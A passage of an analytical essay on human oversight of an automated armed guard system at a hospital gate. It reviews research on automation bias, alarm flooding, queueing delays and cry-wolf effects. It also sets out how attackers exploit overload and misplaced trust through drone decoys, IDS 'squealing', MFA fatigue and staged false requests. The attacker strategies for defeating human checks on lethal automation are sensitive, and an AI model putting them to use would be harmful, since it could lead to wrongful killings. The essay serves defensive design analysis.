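Sixty percent is still much higher than the rate among expert officers. When they judged the difficult scenarios while the researchers were preparing the experiment, they chose to attack only 20 percent of the time, according to the supplement to *Split-Second Decisions*. The comparison is loose because the experts were few and were helping to select scenarios, not playing a drone operator through dozens of trials. But it suggests that training and setting can change the attack rate far more than time pressure did.

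Time pressure made participants feel slightly less responsible. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating was about 71 with 4 seconds to decide and 73 with 15. AI advice made a larger difference, with an average of 69 with it and 75 without it. Participants did not attack significantly more often when they had less time or when they had AI advice, which suggests that small changes in reported feelings are poor evidence of what people will do.

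Daly's figures don't support a general tendency to approve under pressure either. Among people who had no reason to suspect the program, acceptance rose only from 82 to 84 percent under a heavier load. It had little room to rise, but a strong tendency should have raised it more.

At the gate, a tendency to approve is harder to separate from reliance on the machine. The drone operators' AI could recommend either attacking or holding fire, so relying on it more would not necessarily lead to more attacks. Every request from the guard system is a recommendation to shoot, so any extra reliance on it leads directly to more approvals.

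The experiments give more reason to expect a hurried officer to miss something than to become eager to fire. An attacker who wants her to fire on a van carrying a family only needs her to overlook the children in the back seat, because everything else she sees will match the request.

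## Do soldiers trust a machine's recommendation too much or too little?

An officer who overlooks the children in the back seat may have relied on the machine to check for them. Many lawyers and ethicists expect soldiers to defer to software routinely, until their approval becomes a formality. Governments share this concern. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI that calls for training personnel in ways that reduce automation bias (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, *What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026).

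Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, objects that scholars often assert without evidence that soldiers defer to machines, and overlook algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine's advice that is often found when the stakes are high. Experiments have found both tendencies. Which one appears seems to depend partly on whether people see the machine's advice before or after making up their own minds.

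### Wrong instructions and missing alerts

Much of the case for automation bias goes back to Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when any of four gauges went into the red, and reported each marked point they passed on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

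The aid failed on 12 of the 100 events. On six it gave no alert, and a student who missed the event made an error of omission. On the other six it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, and a student who followed it made an error of commission. The researchers had told the students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right. The average scores in *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, work out to the following error rates.

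| Events | Errors with the aid | Errors without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 6% | 18% |
| 6 that the aid did not flag | 41% | 3% |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 65% | no instruction to follow |
| All 100 | 11% | 16% |

The students did better overall with the aid, because it was usually right. But they missed far more of the events it failed to flag, and they followed most of its six wrong instructions. Nine students followed all six, and only one followed none.

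The students thought the aid could make mistakes. On average they guessed that it gave the right instruction about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent. Those who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges made more errors of both kinds.

Students had ten seconds to react to a gauge before it returned to normal, and they had to keep steering, which is close to the pace of a short warning at the hospital gate. Nobody was trying to deceive them, though, and a reliable gauge always gave the correct reading. An attacker would try to make the other evidence agree with the false request, which could push the error rate above 65 percent. But the students were playing a game, and they might have checked more carefully before killing someone. The 65 percent therefore can't be used as an upper or lower limit for the error rate at the gate.

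Experienced people make these errors too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes another experiment, in which pilots on a simulated flight received a false engine-fire message. Before the flight, the researchers had reminded them that they could check five other signs of fire, but virtually all of them shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterward, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

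### What happens to attention

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, attribute both kinds of error to how people divide their attention. A person with several tasks can't watch everything, so if a machine handles one task reliably, she looks less often at the information behind it and gives more attention to the tasks she must do herself. The habit does no harm while the machine works, so it grows stronger with each uneventful day. She then isn't looking when the machine misses something, and when it gives a wrong instruction, she may skip the check or look at the contradictory evidence without taking it in.

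This explains how a person can know that a machine is fallible and still follow its mistakes. Even an accurate opinion of the machine doesn't ensure that she looks in the right place at the right moment. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that the problem affects experts as well as beginners and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions don't prevent it.

A second experiment in Skitka's report mostly supports them. Of its 144 students, 48 worked alone and the rest in pairs. Having a partner made no measurable difference to how many wrong directives students followed or how many unflagged events they missed. Neither did telling them they must verify all of the aid's output, nor displaying the word "Verify" beside each directive. Students briefed on automation bias followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong directives, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but the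 briefing did not reduce the number of unflagged events they missed.

Inattention does not explain every case. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form, in which people follow a machine without checking easily available contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they know about that evidence and follow the machine anyway. At the gate, the attacker does not have to hide the children in the van from an officer with either form. An officer with the weak form never looks in the back, while one with the strong form sees the children and still approves the shot because the software has classified the van as an attack.

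### When people answer before the machine

In a later group of experiments, participants formed their own judgment before they saw any advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail.

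Each person classified ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some features partly or fully hidden. In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI system or a human analyst, which the researchers described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random, so about half of it was wrong.

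Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more background tended to rely on it too much, but this over-reliance leveled off among people with the most. The researchers compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. The study provides little evidence about real experts, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

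Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure reliance on the AI, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

| Share of easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
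|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer to match wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias than the public, and that algorithm aversion is much more common than automation bias in both groups. The evidence for the first conclusion is fairly good. In rounds with wrong advice, cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for the public, after adjustment for differences such as age and skill at the task.

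The conclusion about aversion is much weaker. The table's figures for cadets cover 516 rounds, about the number of easier rounds in which they received any AI advice. The advice would have been right in roughly 258 of them, and Kahn and colleagues count 229 rejections of right advice, nearly nine in ten. But cadets had correctly identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft without help, so their first answer was probably right in most of those 258 rounds. The count therefore seems to include many rounds in which a cadet kept a correct answer that the AI agreed with.

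The experiment also can't show that anyone rejected the AI more often than its accuracy warranted, because the advice was random. With only two possible answers, advice that is wrong half the time is no better than a coin toss. Participants had no way to know this in advance, but ignoring the AI completely would not have made them less accurate on average.

The order of events may also have made the cadets more independent of the AI, as in the drone experiment. A cadet who has just identified an aircraft has a reason to defend that answer, while Skitka's students, like the officer at the gate, could wait for an alert before looking. The West Point experiment also could not measure errors of omission, because participants had to examine every aircraft whether or not the AI had flagged it.

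The AI's mistakes were random, and in the easier rounds the visible features gave them away. An attacker trying to deceive soldiers would manipulate those features. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6 percent when it was still in testing. Giving more weight to a well-tested system is sensible in ordinary use, but if an attacker staged the case, the system's good test record would make the false request more persuasive.

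It is also uncertain how far the result applies to other soldiers. The cadets were volunteers, and the researchers surveyed them three years after they surveyed the public, by which time many more people had used AI. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026). The study did not compare cadets with and without AI training, so it can't show that the training made the difference.

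### Reluctance when civilians may die

The largest of the military experiments tested judgments about strikes instead of aircraft shapes. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky ran them with Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech and Michael Gross of the University of Haifa. The researchers built a replica of an AI system that a military had used to help select targets. Participants judged simulated strikes using intelligence from either the AI or human analysts, according to the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*.

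Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from people rather than a machine. The difference was largest when the strike was likely to cause a lot of harm to civilians and their property. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

This result is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically prefer a machine's recommendation to a person's. Caution about civilian harm can't explain it alone, because the same caution should apply to a strike that a human analyst recommends. The participants seem to have wanted more reassurance from the AI than from a human analyst.

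But officers can prefer human sources and still approve many bad recommendations from a machine. Suppose they approve 80 percent of false requests from human analysts and 60 percent of false requests from software. They favor the analysts, but they still approve most of the software's false requests. Determining whether the participants' reluctance prevented mistakes would require comparing their answers with the truth about each target.

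*AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the study's abstract, which mentions no time limit, no error rate for the AI and no enemy planting false intelligence. The results are therefore evidence of which source soldiers prefer, but not of how well they would detect a staged target or how they would behave with a minute to decide.

The experiments also tested whether explanations change this preference. When participants received more detail about the basis for a recommendation, the gap between the AI and the human analysts disappeared. According to the abstract, the explanations also led participants to evaluate the AI's recommendations more thoughtfully.

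At the gate, an explanation that cited planted radio chatter would only make the attacker's story more convincing. Reducing the officer's reluctance to trust the machine would then lead to more wrongful approvals, unless the explanation also included details she could check elsewhere.

### How an attacker can use either tendency

If officers tend to accept the machine's recommendations, an enemy who wants the gun to kill a family benefits. An enemy with a real bomb is better off if they tend to reject them. The invented figures below show how an enemy could choose an attack based on the officers' habits.

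| Officers' tendency | False requests approved | Real attacks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | 60% | 2% |
| Aversion | 10% | 40% |

When officers defer to the machine, an enemy who sends the family succeeds six times in ten, while one who sends the real bomb almost never does. When officers distrust the machine, the bomb gets through four times in ten. An enemy who can do either would choose the attack that suits the officers on duty. A hospital that trained its officers only to distrust the machine might protect families in vans but put its patients at greater risk.

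If officers are most reluctant to act on a machine's advice when civilians are at risk, as the Israeli results suggest, a bomber could encourage a refusal by approaching through a crowded street or carrying passengers. The officer may then have good reason to refuse, even if the attack is real. An attacker who wants a wrongful approval would instead stage a false attack on an empty road, where the only people at risk appear to be the attackers.

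Deference to the guard system can also help the bomber. If he disguises his truck as an ambulance and the system raises no alarm, the officer receives no request. She could still notice the truck on her cameras and raise the alarm herself, but she is less likely to be watching them if she relies on the system to alert her.

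## What happens when alarms arrive faster than an operator can handle them?

An officer who relies on the guard system to alert her needs the alerts to be few enough to read. Decades of experience in refinery and power station control rooms show how alert flooding affects trained operators, though in most of these cases nobody was trying to hide one alarm among the others.

### Milford Haven, 24 July 1994

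In July 1994, a lightning strike disrupted the process at the Texaco and Gulf oil refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. For several hours, the operators faced more than one alarm every two or three seconds, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, a guide by a former inspector at the Health and Safety Executive. Meanwhile, several operators failed to notice liquid building up in a knock-out vessel, a drum that catches liquid carried along by gas. The vessel overfilled and an explosion followed. Repairs cost about £48 million.

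In the last 11 minutes, two operators had 275 alarms to recognize, acknowledge and act on. That is one every 2.4 seconds, or one every 4.8 seconds for each operator if they split the work perfectly. The fastest total in Stanton and Baber's table of alarm-handling times was 17 seconds, and at that pace the two could have fully handled about 78 of the 275. Noticing, acknowledging and making a first assessment took at least four seconds in the same table, so they had barely enough time for those steps on each alarm.

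The display did little to help the operators choose which alarms to read. It showed most of the system's 2,040 alarms as high priority, though many were only for information, and it did not set the safety-critical ones apart. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* adds that the screens gave no proper overview of the process, and that the control system showed a valve as open when it was shut. An operator can catch a false reading by comparing it with other readings, but the alarms left little time for that.

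The alarm flood was one of several causes. HSE also lists poor maintenance, a change to the plant whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Even with few alarms, the two operators might still have believed the valve reading.

HSE recommended afterward that refineries limit alarms to the number an operator can effectively monitor, and that a plant's ultimate safety not rely on a person's response to an alarm. The hospital's guard system cannot meet the second recommendation, because it is designed to send exceptions to a person.

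### Longford and the alarm that means nothing

Operators can start ignoring alarms even when alarms arrive much more slowly. On 25 September 1998, explosions at Esso's gas plant at Longford, Australia, killed two people, injured eight and cut off Melbourne's gas for two weeks. Investigators found that operators there routinely ignored alarms, according to the Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011). They received 300 to 400 a day, about one every four minutes. Andrew Hopkins's *Lessons from Longford* reports that in one incident Esso's investigators counted 8,500 in a 12-hour shift, about 12 a minute.

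An operator who gets one alarm every four minutes has time to look at each. But Hunter, Henderson and Embrey (2015), in *Development of an alarm analysis process for use within the process industries*, note that the company habitually ran the plant beyond the alarms' set points, the values at which they go off, so an alarm often meant that the plant was running as usual. An officer who has received false requests for months could similarly learn to ignore them, even without a flood of requests.

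### How far real plants exceed the benchmark

The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA) publishes the best-known benchmarks in its Publication 191 (first edition 1999, third edition 2013). In steady operation, an operator should get no more than one alarm every ten minutes on average. In the first ten minutes after a major upset, the operator should get fewer than ten. Atkinson (2015), in *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms*, describes the guide as effectively mandatory in high-hazard industries.

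The Energy Institute set the benchmarks beside measurements from Matrikon, a company that sold alarm-management software. The figures date from 2011 or earlier.

| | Benchmark | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in a day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 900 |
| Average in ten minutes | 1 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Peak in ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 | 180 |

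The averages are uncertain. Two thousand alarms a day works out to about 14 in ten minutes, not 8, and Atkinson gives an industry average of only 2 to 4, based on a 1997 report for HSE and the 2013 edition of the guide. The peaks are so far above the benchmark that errors of this size hardly matter. The power industry's peak is even higher than the rate at Milford Haven, which averaged 250 alarms per ten minutes over its last 11 minutes.

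Hunter and colleagues warn against judging an alarm system by alarm counts alone, because a count doesn't show whether the operator could respond to the alarm that mattered. A hospital could meet the EEMUA benchmark all year and still have an officer who can't handle a single real request.

### Experiments on alarm rate

In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton, Harrison and colleagues tried to separate the effect of too many alarms from the effect of too many irrelevant ones. They had 45 volunteers sort alarm messages from a real power station as the messages scrolled up a screen. The volunteers clicked one of four buttons if a message was a target and a fifth if it was not. In spare moments, they judged whether pairs of rotated figures matched.

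Messages arrived every one, four or eight seconds, and 2, 6 or 10 percent of them were targets. People detected targets significantly worse at one message a second than at the two slower rates, which did not differ measurably from each other. The share of targets made no measurable difference to detection. With only five people in each of the nine conditions, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

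The volunteers only had to match words, which is much easier than working out what has gone wrong in a plant or whether a van is carrying a bomb. Someone who had to investigate each message would probably fall behind when messages arrived at a far lower rate. Stanton and colleagues cite a more realistic simulation by Hollywell and Marshall (1994), in which control-room operators were comfortable with 15 messages a minute if they had no other tasks. Operators in a real emergency have many other tasks, and the Energy Institute warns that at as few as 10 alarms a minute they will quickly abandon the alarm list and try to solve the problem without it.

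Skilled operators cope with a burst of alarms by using only some of them. In a 1972 study by Duncan, also cited by Stanton and colleagues, seven alarms came up at once, and the skilled operator never seemed to use more than four and often used only one. This works if the operator picks the right ones, but Atkinson's results give some reason to doubt that different operators would pick the same ones.

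Atkinson was testing a questionnaire from the EEMUA guide that asks operators how useful each alarm was. In a realistic simulator, 13 qualified operators rated the same 28 alarms, which arrived at a slow 2 to 4 per ten minutes. Their agreement was 0.18, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Five of them thought one particular alarm called for action, three thought it called for a check, four merely noted it, and one called it a nuisance. Agreement in a second group of six operators was 0.20. Rating an alarm is different from choosing one in a crisis, and the low scores may be partly due to the questionnaire. Still, a designer can't assume that any competent officer would choose the same request from a backlog.

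### The THERP estimates

*Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) is the draft edition of THERP, the handbook that SPAR-H's developers worked from. It models one operator facing several alarms that sound almost together. The operator fails to act on the first alarm she turns to 1 time in 10,000, and on the second 1 time in 1,000. The error rate then doubles with each further alarm until it reaches 1 in 4 at the tenth, and it stays at that level for any later alarms.

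An analyst usually doesn't know what order the operator will respond to the alarms in, so the handbook averages these rates to get the chance that the operator fails to act on any particular alarm.

| Alarms sounding together | Chance of failing to act on a given alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.0006 |
| 5 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.05 |
| 11 to 15 | 0.10 |
| 16 to 20 | 0.15 |
| 21 to 40 | 0.20 |
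| More than 40 | 0.25 |

Swain and Guttmann estimate that a failure is 500 times as likely with ten alarms as with one, but they call their values speculative and allow for an error of a factor of ten in either direction. They took the ceiling of 0.25 from their estimate for people under high stress. They had the failure probability double rather than rise more steeply because they assumed that a burst of alarms rouses the operator. The upper bound reaches 0.999, partly because some operators may ignore alarms on purpose, as happened in the 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident.

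The model also fits a burst better than a flood that goes on for hours, because it treats 275 alarms the same as 41. When two operators share the panels, the handbook assumes that the second is more likely to miss an alarm that the first has missed. Its formula would give a failure rate of about 9 percent per alarm for the pair at Milford Haven, but by the timing calculation above, they had no time to deal fully with about 70 percent of the alarms. The estimates also cover only whether the operator starts to act, not whether she does the right thing.

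The handbook's estimates are more pessimistic for alarms that an operator silences and then leaves. If she has not acted within about a minute of turning to an alarm, Swain and Guttmann assume she has forgotten it. The warning light stays on, but it is now one of perhaps twenty or more steady lights on the panels. Swain and Guttmann give her a 5 percent chance of noticing it each time she scans them. With four hourly scans left in her shift, she has about a 19 percent chance of ever coming back to it.

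### A queue at the gate

Delay builds up well before the officer runs out of capacity. The standard way to calculate it is a model that queueing theorists call M/M/1. Requests arrive at random, independently of one another, at a steady average rate. Review times also vary at random, with many short reviews and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). One reviewer takes the requests in order, and no request leaves the queue unanswered. Then

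*mean time from arrival to answer = 1 ÷ (reviews she can do per minute − requests arriving per minute)*

If a review takes one minute on average, the same model gives the figures in the last column below, which show how many answers come within two minutes. A van traveling at 60 kilometers an hour covers two kilometers in that time.

| Requests per minute | Mean time to an answer | Answered within two minutes |
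|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 1 minute | 86% |
| 0.5 | 2 minutes | 63% |
| 0.9 | 10 minutes | 18% |
| 1 or more | grows without limit | falls toward zero |

At 0.9 requests a minute, the officer keeps up and has nothing to do for a tenth of her shift, but more than four out of five answers would come too late to stop the van. A supervisor who looked only at her workload might think the hospital had the right number of staff. The result depends somewhat on the assumptions. If every review took exactly one minute, the mean times would be 1.5 and 5.5 minutes instead of 2 and 10. Requests that come in bunches would make the delays longer.

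At ten requests a minute, the officer can't keep up. After ten minutes she has received 100 requests and had time to review ten. She can review ten fully and leave the other 90, or give all 100 six seconds each. The quickest investigation in Stanton and Baber's table took longer than six seconds.

### Unread requests and bulk answers

If the officer properly reviews ten of the 100 requests, chosen at random, a request about a real attack has a 90 percent chance of going unread. Under the approval rule, the gun then doesn't fire and the bomber reaches the wards. Under a veto rule, the gun fires unless the officer objects, so the danger is to the family in the van. Either way, the log records the unanswered request, so the hospital can at least find out that its check has failed.

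If she spreads her time across all the requests, the record will be more misleading. With six seconds for each, she will tend to form one opinion of the whole batch and apply it to every request. Some software makes this easy, as the accept-all menu item in Daly's experiment did. Nuclear operators may do something similar with alarms. Swain and Guttmann saw some operators grow annoyed during equipment tests that kept setting off alarms, and expected that such operators might eventually silence an alarm without checking that it came from the test. They raised their error estimate tenfold to account for this, even for a single alarm.

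If she refuses every request, she blocks the real one along with the false ones. Approving them all would kill the family as well as any bomber. The log would show 100 requests and 100 prompt decisions either way.

The industrial record suggests that people are more likely to dismiss alerts in bulk than to approve requests in bulk. Operators at Longford had learned that nothing usually happened when they ignored an alarm, and an officer who has seen only false requests would have learned the same about refusing them. But an alarm is not a request for permission, so control rooms offer little evidence of how a flooded reviewer behaves when a machine needs her approval to act.

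### One cause or many

The alarms in an accidental flood often share a physical cause. When a pump fails, the flow, pressure and level downstream can all go out of range, and each sets off its own alarm. An operator who recognizes the pattern can deal with them all at once. Stanton and Baber argued in 1995 that operators diagnose faults more from the accumulated pattern of alarms than from single messages. In Swain and Guttmann's model, any set of alarms that trained operators treat as a unit also counts as one. Forty alarms from one failed pump could then have the same error rate as a single alarm, if the crew had trained for that failure.

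Accidental floods also repeat, so engineers can study them and remove some of the causes. At one petrochemical plant that the Energy Institute describes, nine alarms produced 85 percent of all alarm activity, and one of them went off 921 times in a week. A crew that can't make sense of its alarms can often shut the unit down safely, as HSE thinks the operators at Milford Haven should have done.

Forty vehicles approaching a hospital have forty different drivers, so finding that the first 39 are harmless doesn't make the fortieth harmless. The officer may recognize that someone is flooding her with requests and still not know which ones are real. If an enemy arranged the flood, he will have made the fortieth vehicle look like the others, so her skill at reading alarms as a pattern works in his favor. The average error rates in the THERP table no longer apply either, because they are valid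 only if the important alarm is equally likely to come anywhere in the order. With ten alarms the average error rate is 0.05, but if the enemy can make sure that the officer reaches his request last, the rate for that request is 0.25.

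## How can an attacker bring these conditions about?

Attackers in several fields have deliberately caused overload, haste and misplaced trust, though the documented targets were rarely people deciding whether to kill. The most complete records come from the air war over Ukraine and from computer security.

### Decoys over Ukraine

Russia attacks Ukraine with large numbers of Shaheds, Iranian-designed drones that fly into a target and explode, mixed with cheap decoys. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) reports that Russia launched 5,131 drones that month, about 40 percent of them decoys. The decoys serve mainly to distract and exhaust the air defenses. Some also carry a small warhead or a camera, so a crew that recognizes a decoy still can't safely ignore it.

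The share of decoys usually rises in the biggest raids. On three nights in December, Anokhin's figures were as follows.

| Period | Drones launched | Armed drones among them | Hits | Hits per 100 launched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 5–6 | 653 | 300 | 60 | 9.2 |
| December 22–23 | 635 | 400 | 39 | 6.1 |
| December 26–27 | 519 | 300 | 25 | 4.8 |
| Whole month | 5,131 | 3,065 | 886 | 17.3 |

A drone in a big raid was less likely to hit something than one in a smaller raid, which is the opposite of what we would expect if flooding simply overwhelmed the crews. This is partly because big raids often go deep into Ukraine, while many smaller ones strike near the front, where the flight is short. Russia also usually sends the drones in a big raid along with missiles, and Anokhin thinks their more important purpose is to wear down the defenses so that the much more expensive missiles get through.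 The drones' hit rate is therefore a poor measure of whether the flood worked. A better measure would be how often missiles got through with and without a flood of drones around them.

Crews cope with a flood by choosing the most dangerous targets first, and Russia has learned to exploit that too. Some wooden decoys carry devices that make them look like large transport aircraft on radar, according to Euromaidan Press' *Why Russian Shahed explosive drones increasingly evade Ukrainian air defenses* (2025). Russia has also armed a few Shaheds with air-to-air missiles, which threaten the helicopters that hunt them. *From Shahed to Geran*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recounts that Russia was fitting other drones with dummy missiles within four months of the first armed Shahed. In Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones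 to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses*, the Ukrainian drone specialist Serhii Beskrestnov predicts that every interceptor unit will try to destroy such an "important" target. A decoy with a dummy missile therefore lengthens the queue of targets and also goes to the front of it.

Russia has also shortened the time defenders have to respond by fitting drones with jet engines. The propeller-driven model flies at up to about 185 kilometers an hour and the newest jet models at 500 to 600, according to Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026). At those speeds, the propeller-driven model covers the last 20 kilometers in about six and a half minutes and the jets in two to two and a half. Russia launched around 350 jet drones in June 2026 and 1,500 in July, according to *How the battle for Ukraine’s skies changed in 2026* (2026). It launched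 1,126 in the week of November 22 to 28.

Ukraine's General Staff reported that its forces stopped 77.4 percent of the jets that week and 91 percent of the other drones and decoys, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. This is good evidence that speed helps the attacker, but weaker evidence that it worsens crews' judgment, because many Ukrainian interceptor drones are too slow to catch a jet.

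Russia's shift to faster jet drones at first reduced how many it launched, because jets are harder to build. The monthly total fell from nearly 7,500 drones in May to under 5,000 in July, according to the Kyiv Independent. By late November, however, Russia was launching about 273 a day, a pace of more than 8,000 a month, and nearly 60 percent were jets, so it had both large numbers and speed.

The Ukrainian crews are deciding whether to shoot at machines. Shooting at a decoy wastes ammunition but kills nobody, unless a friendly or civilian aircraft is nearby, so the crews can sensibly fire at nearly everything, but the officer at the hospital gate can't.

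### False alerts on computer networks

An attacker can deliberately flood a security analyst with false alerts. An intrusion detector watches network traffic and alerts an analyst when some of it matches the pattern of a known attack. The patterns in Snort, a popular free detector, were public, so anyone could generate harmless traffic that matched them. In 2001, a program called Stick did this automatically. The same year, Patton, Yurcik and Doss tested the idea against Snort in *An Achilles' Heel in Signature-Based IDS* and named it "squealing". They pointed out that an attacker could use the false alerts to condition the people who relied on the detector, or to get it switched off, and then break in.

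Snort's developers responded by making the detector check whether suspicious traffic belonged to a connection that two computers had opened. Much of the fake traffic did not, so the program could discard it before an analyst saw it. An attacker could still cause false alerts, but each one took more work. A hospital could do something similar by refusing to send the officer requests based only on radio chatter. This would not help against real cars that speed up and turn away.

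### Login prompts

Login prompts, unlike industrial alarms, are requests for approval, so they give some evidence of how people respond to a flood of requests. Many organizations use multifactor authentication (MFA), which requires a password and a second proof of identity. In a common version, the user presses "approve" on a phone prompt. An attacker who has stolen the password can trigger that prompt repeatedly. *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), a fact sheet from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, warns of hundreds of prompts in a short time. Users may approve one by accident, to make the prompts stop, or because they assume that one of them must be genuine.

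Microsoft observed about 6,000 such attempts a day between July 2022 and June 2023. Its studies also found that about 1 percent of users accept a simple approval request on the first try, according to Weinert (2022), in *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks*. Weinert was then Microsoft's director of identity security. One percent sounds small, but an attacker with the passwords of 100 people can send each of them a single prompt. If they respond independently, the chance that at least one of them approves is

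1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

Each user in this example gets at most one prompt, so nobody feels flooded or has much reason to complain. An attacker who can try many reviewers doesn't need to exhaust any of them, because he only has to find one who approves without looking.

Microsoft and CISA recommend number matching, in which the login screen shows a number that the user must type into the phone to approve the login. In an attack, the login screen is in front of the attacker, so the user can't see the number. Sending more prompts doesn't help the attacker, because each one comes with a new number. Weinert reports that number matching, combined with showing the user the login's location and the application involved, eliminated these attacks in studies of live customers. The two changes were introduced together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed, and Microsoft was promoting its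 own product. Microsoft has made number matching compulsory for prompts from its Authenticator app, according to ITPro's *Microsoft Authenticator mandates number matching to counter MFA fatigue attacks*.

CISA calls number matching an interim measure and prefers login methods that resist phishing (messages that trick people into giving away access). An attacker can still persuade a victim to type in the matching number. In July 2025, CISA (2025) and its partners still listed prompt flooding among the methods of Scattered Spider, an active criminal group.

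Attackers can also use overload to gain a victim's trust. Microsoft (2025) describes criminals who sign a victim up for thousands of newsletters. The flood of email can bury a fraud alert or a password reset. It also gives the criminals an excuse to call as technical support and offer to fix the problem. The victim then installs software that gives them access. In another scheme, the attacker starts a login and persuades the victim to enter the code for it on a genuine-looking page. Microsoft saw 93 percent of a twelve-month period's cases of this second scheme in the last six months.

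The gate officer never starts a request herself, so she has no number of her own to match. The nearest equivalent would be a fact she must get from outside the guard system before the approve button works, such as the van's license plate, read to her by the checkpoint. The email scheme suggests that an enemy would respond by telephoning her first and claiming to be the checkpoint.

The comparison with login prompts is also limited because an officer knows that her approval may kill someone, and approving one request would not stop the next. A user who approves a login prompt puts an account at risk, perhaps without realizing it, and makes the prompts stop. Probably fewer than 1 percent of officers would approve a shot as casually as users approve a login, but nobody seems to have measured it.

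### Egypt's exercises and the cry-wolf effect

A more patient attacker can cause false alarms until the defender learns to dismiss them. In the spring of 1973, Egypt appeared to be preparing to attack Israeli forces across the Suez Canal. Israel went on alert and called up some of its reserves, although its chief of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, thought war unlikely. No attack came. Egypt kept calling up reservists and sending them home, and at the start of October it began what it described as another exercise. Israeli intelligence largely accepted this explanation for the troops massing at the canal, and on October 6 Egypt and Syria attacked.

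Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, claimed in his memoir *In Search of Identity* (1978) that he had planned it this way. By his account, he induced Israel to mobilize twice that year at a cost of $10 million each time, and Israel's defense minister, Moshe Dayan, later gave this as his reason for not mobilizing a third time. Sadat had an obvious interest in looking cunning, and some historians think he seriously considered attacking in the spring and put it off. Israeli intelligence also believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and analysts who held that belief would have discounted the warnings even without the false alarms.

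Discounting an alarm that has always been false is not foolish in itself. A simple rule from the mathematician Laplace gives the chance that the next alarm is real after *n* alarms that were all false, for someone who began with no idea how often alarms are real:

*chance that the next alarm is real = 1 ÷ (n + 2)*

By Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that the next alarm is real is 1 in 3 after one false alarm and 1 in 22 after twenty. The rule assumes that something like chance decides which alarms are real. When an enemy decides, it may stage twenty harmless exercises to prepare for a real attack.

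People respond less to alarms after repeated false ones, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots did a task like flying while a display warned them of nearby traffic. As the display gave more false alerts, the pilots complied with it less. They also did better at the flying task, presumably because they paid less attention to the alerts.

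The same effect seems to have been absent among professional air traffic controllers. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar records around 495 alerts that warned of two aircraft getting too close. Forty-five percent of the alerts were false, and the share ranged from 28 to 58 percent. Controllers at centers with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but they seem to have been ignoring the false ones. There was no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that these controllers responded more slowly.

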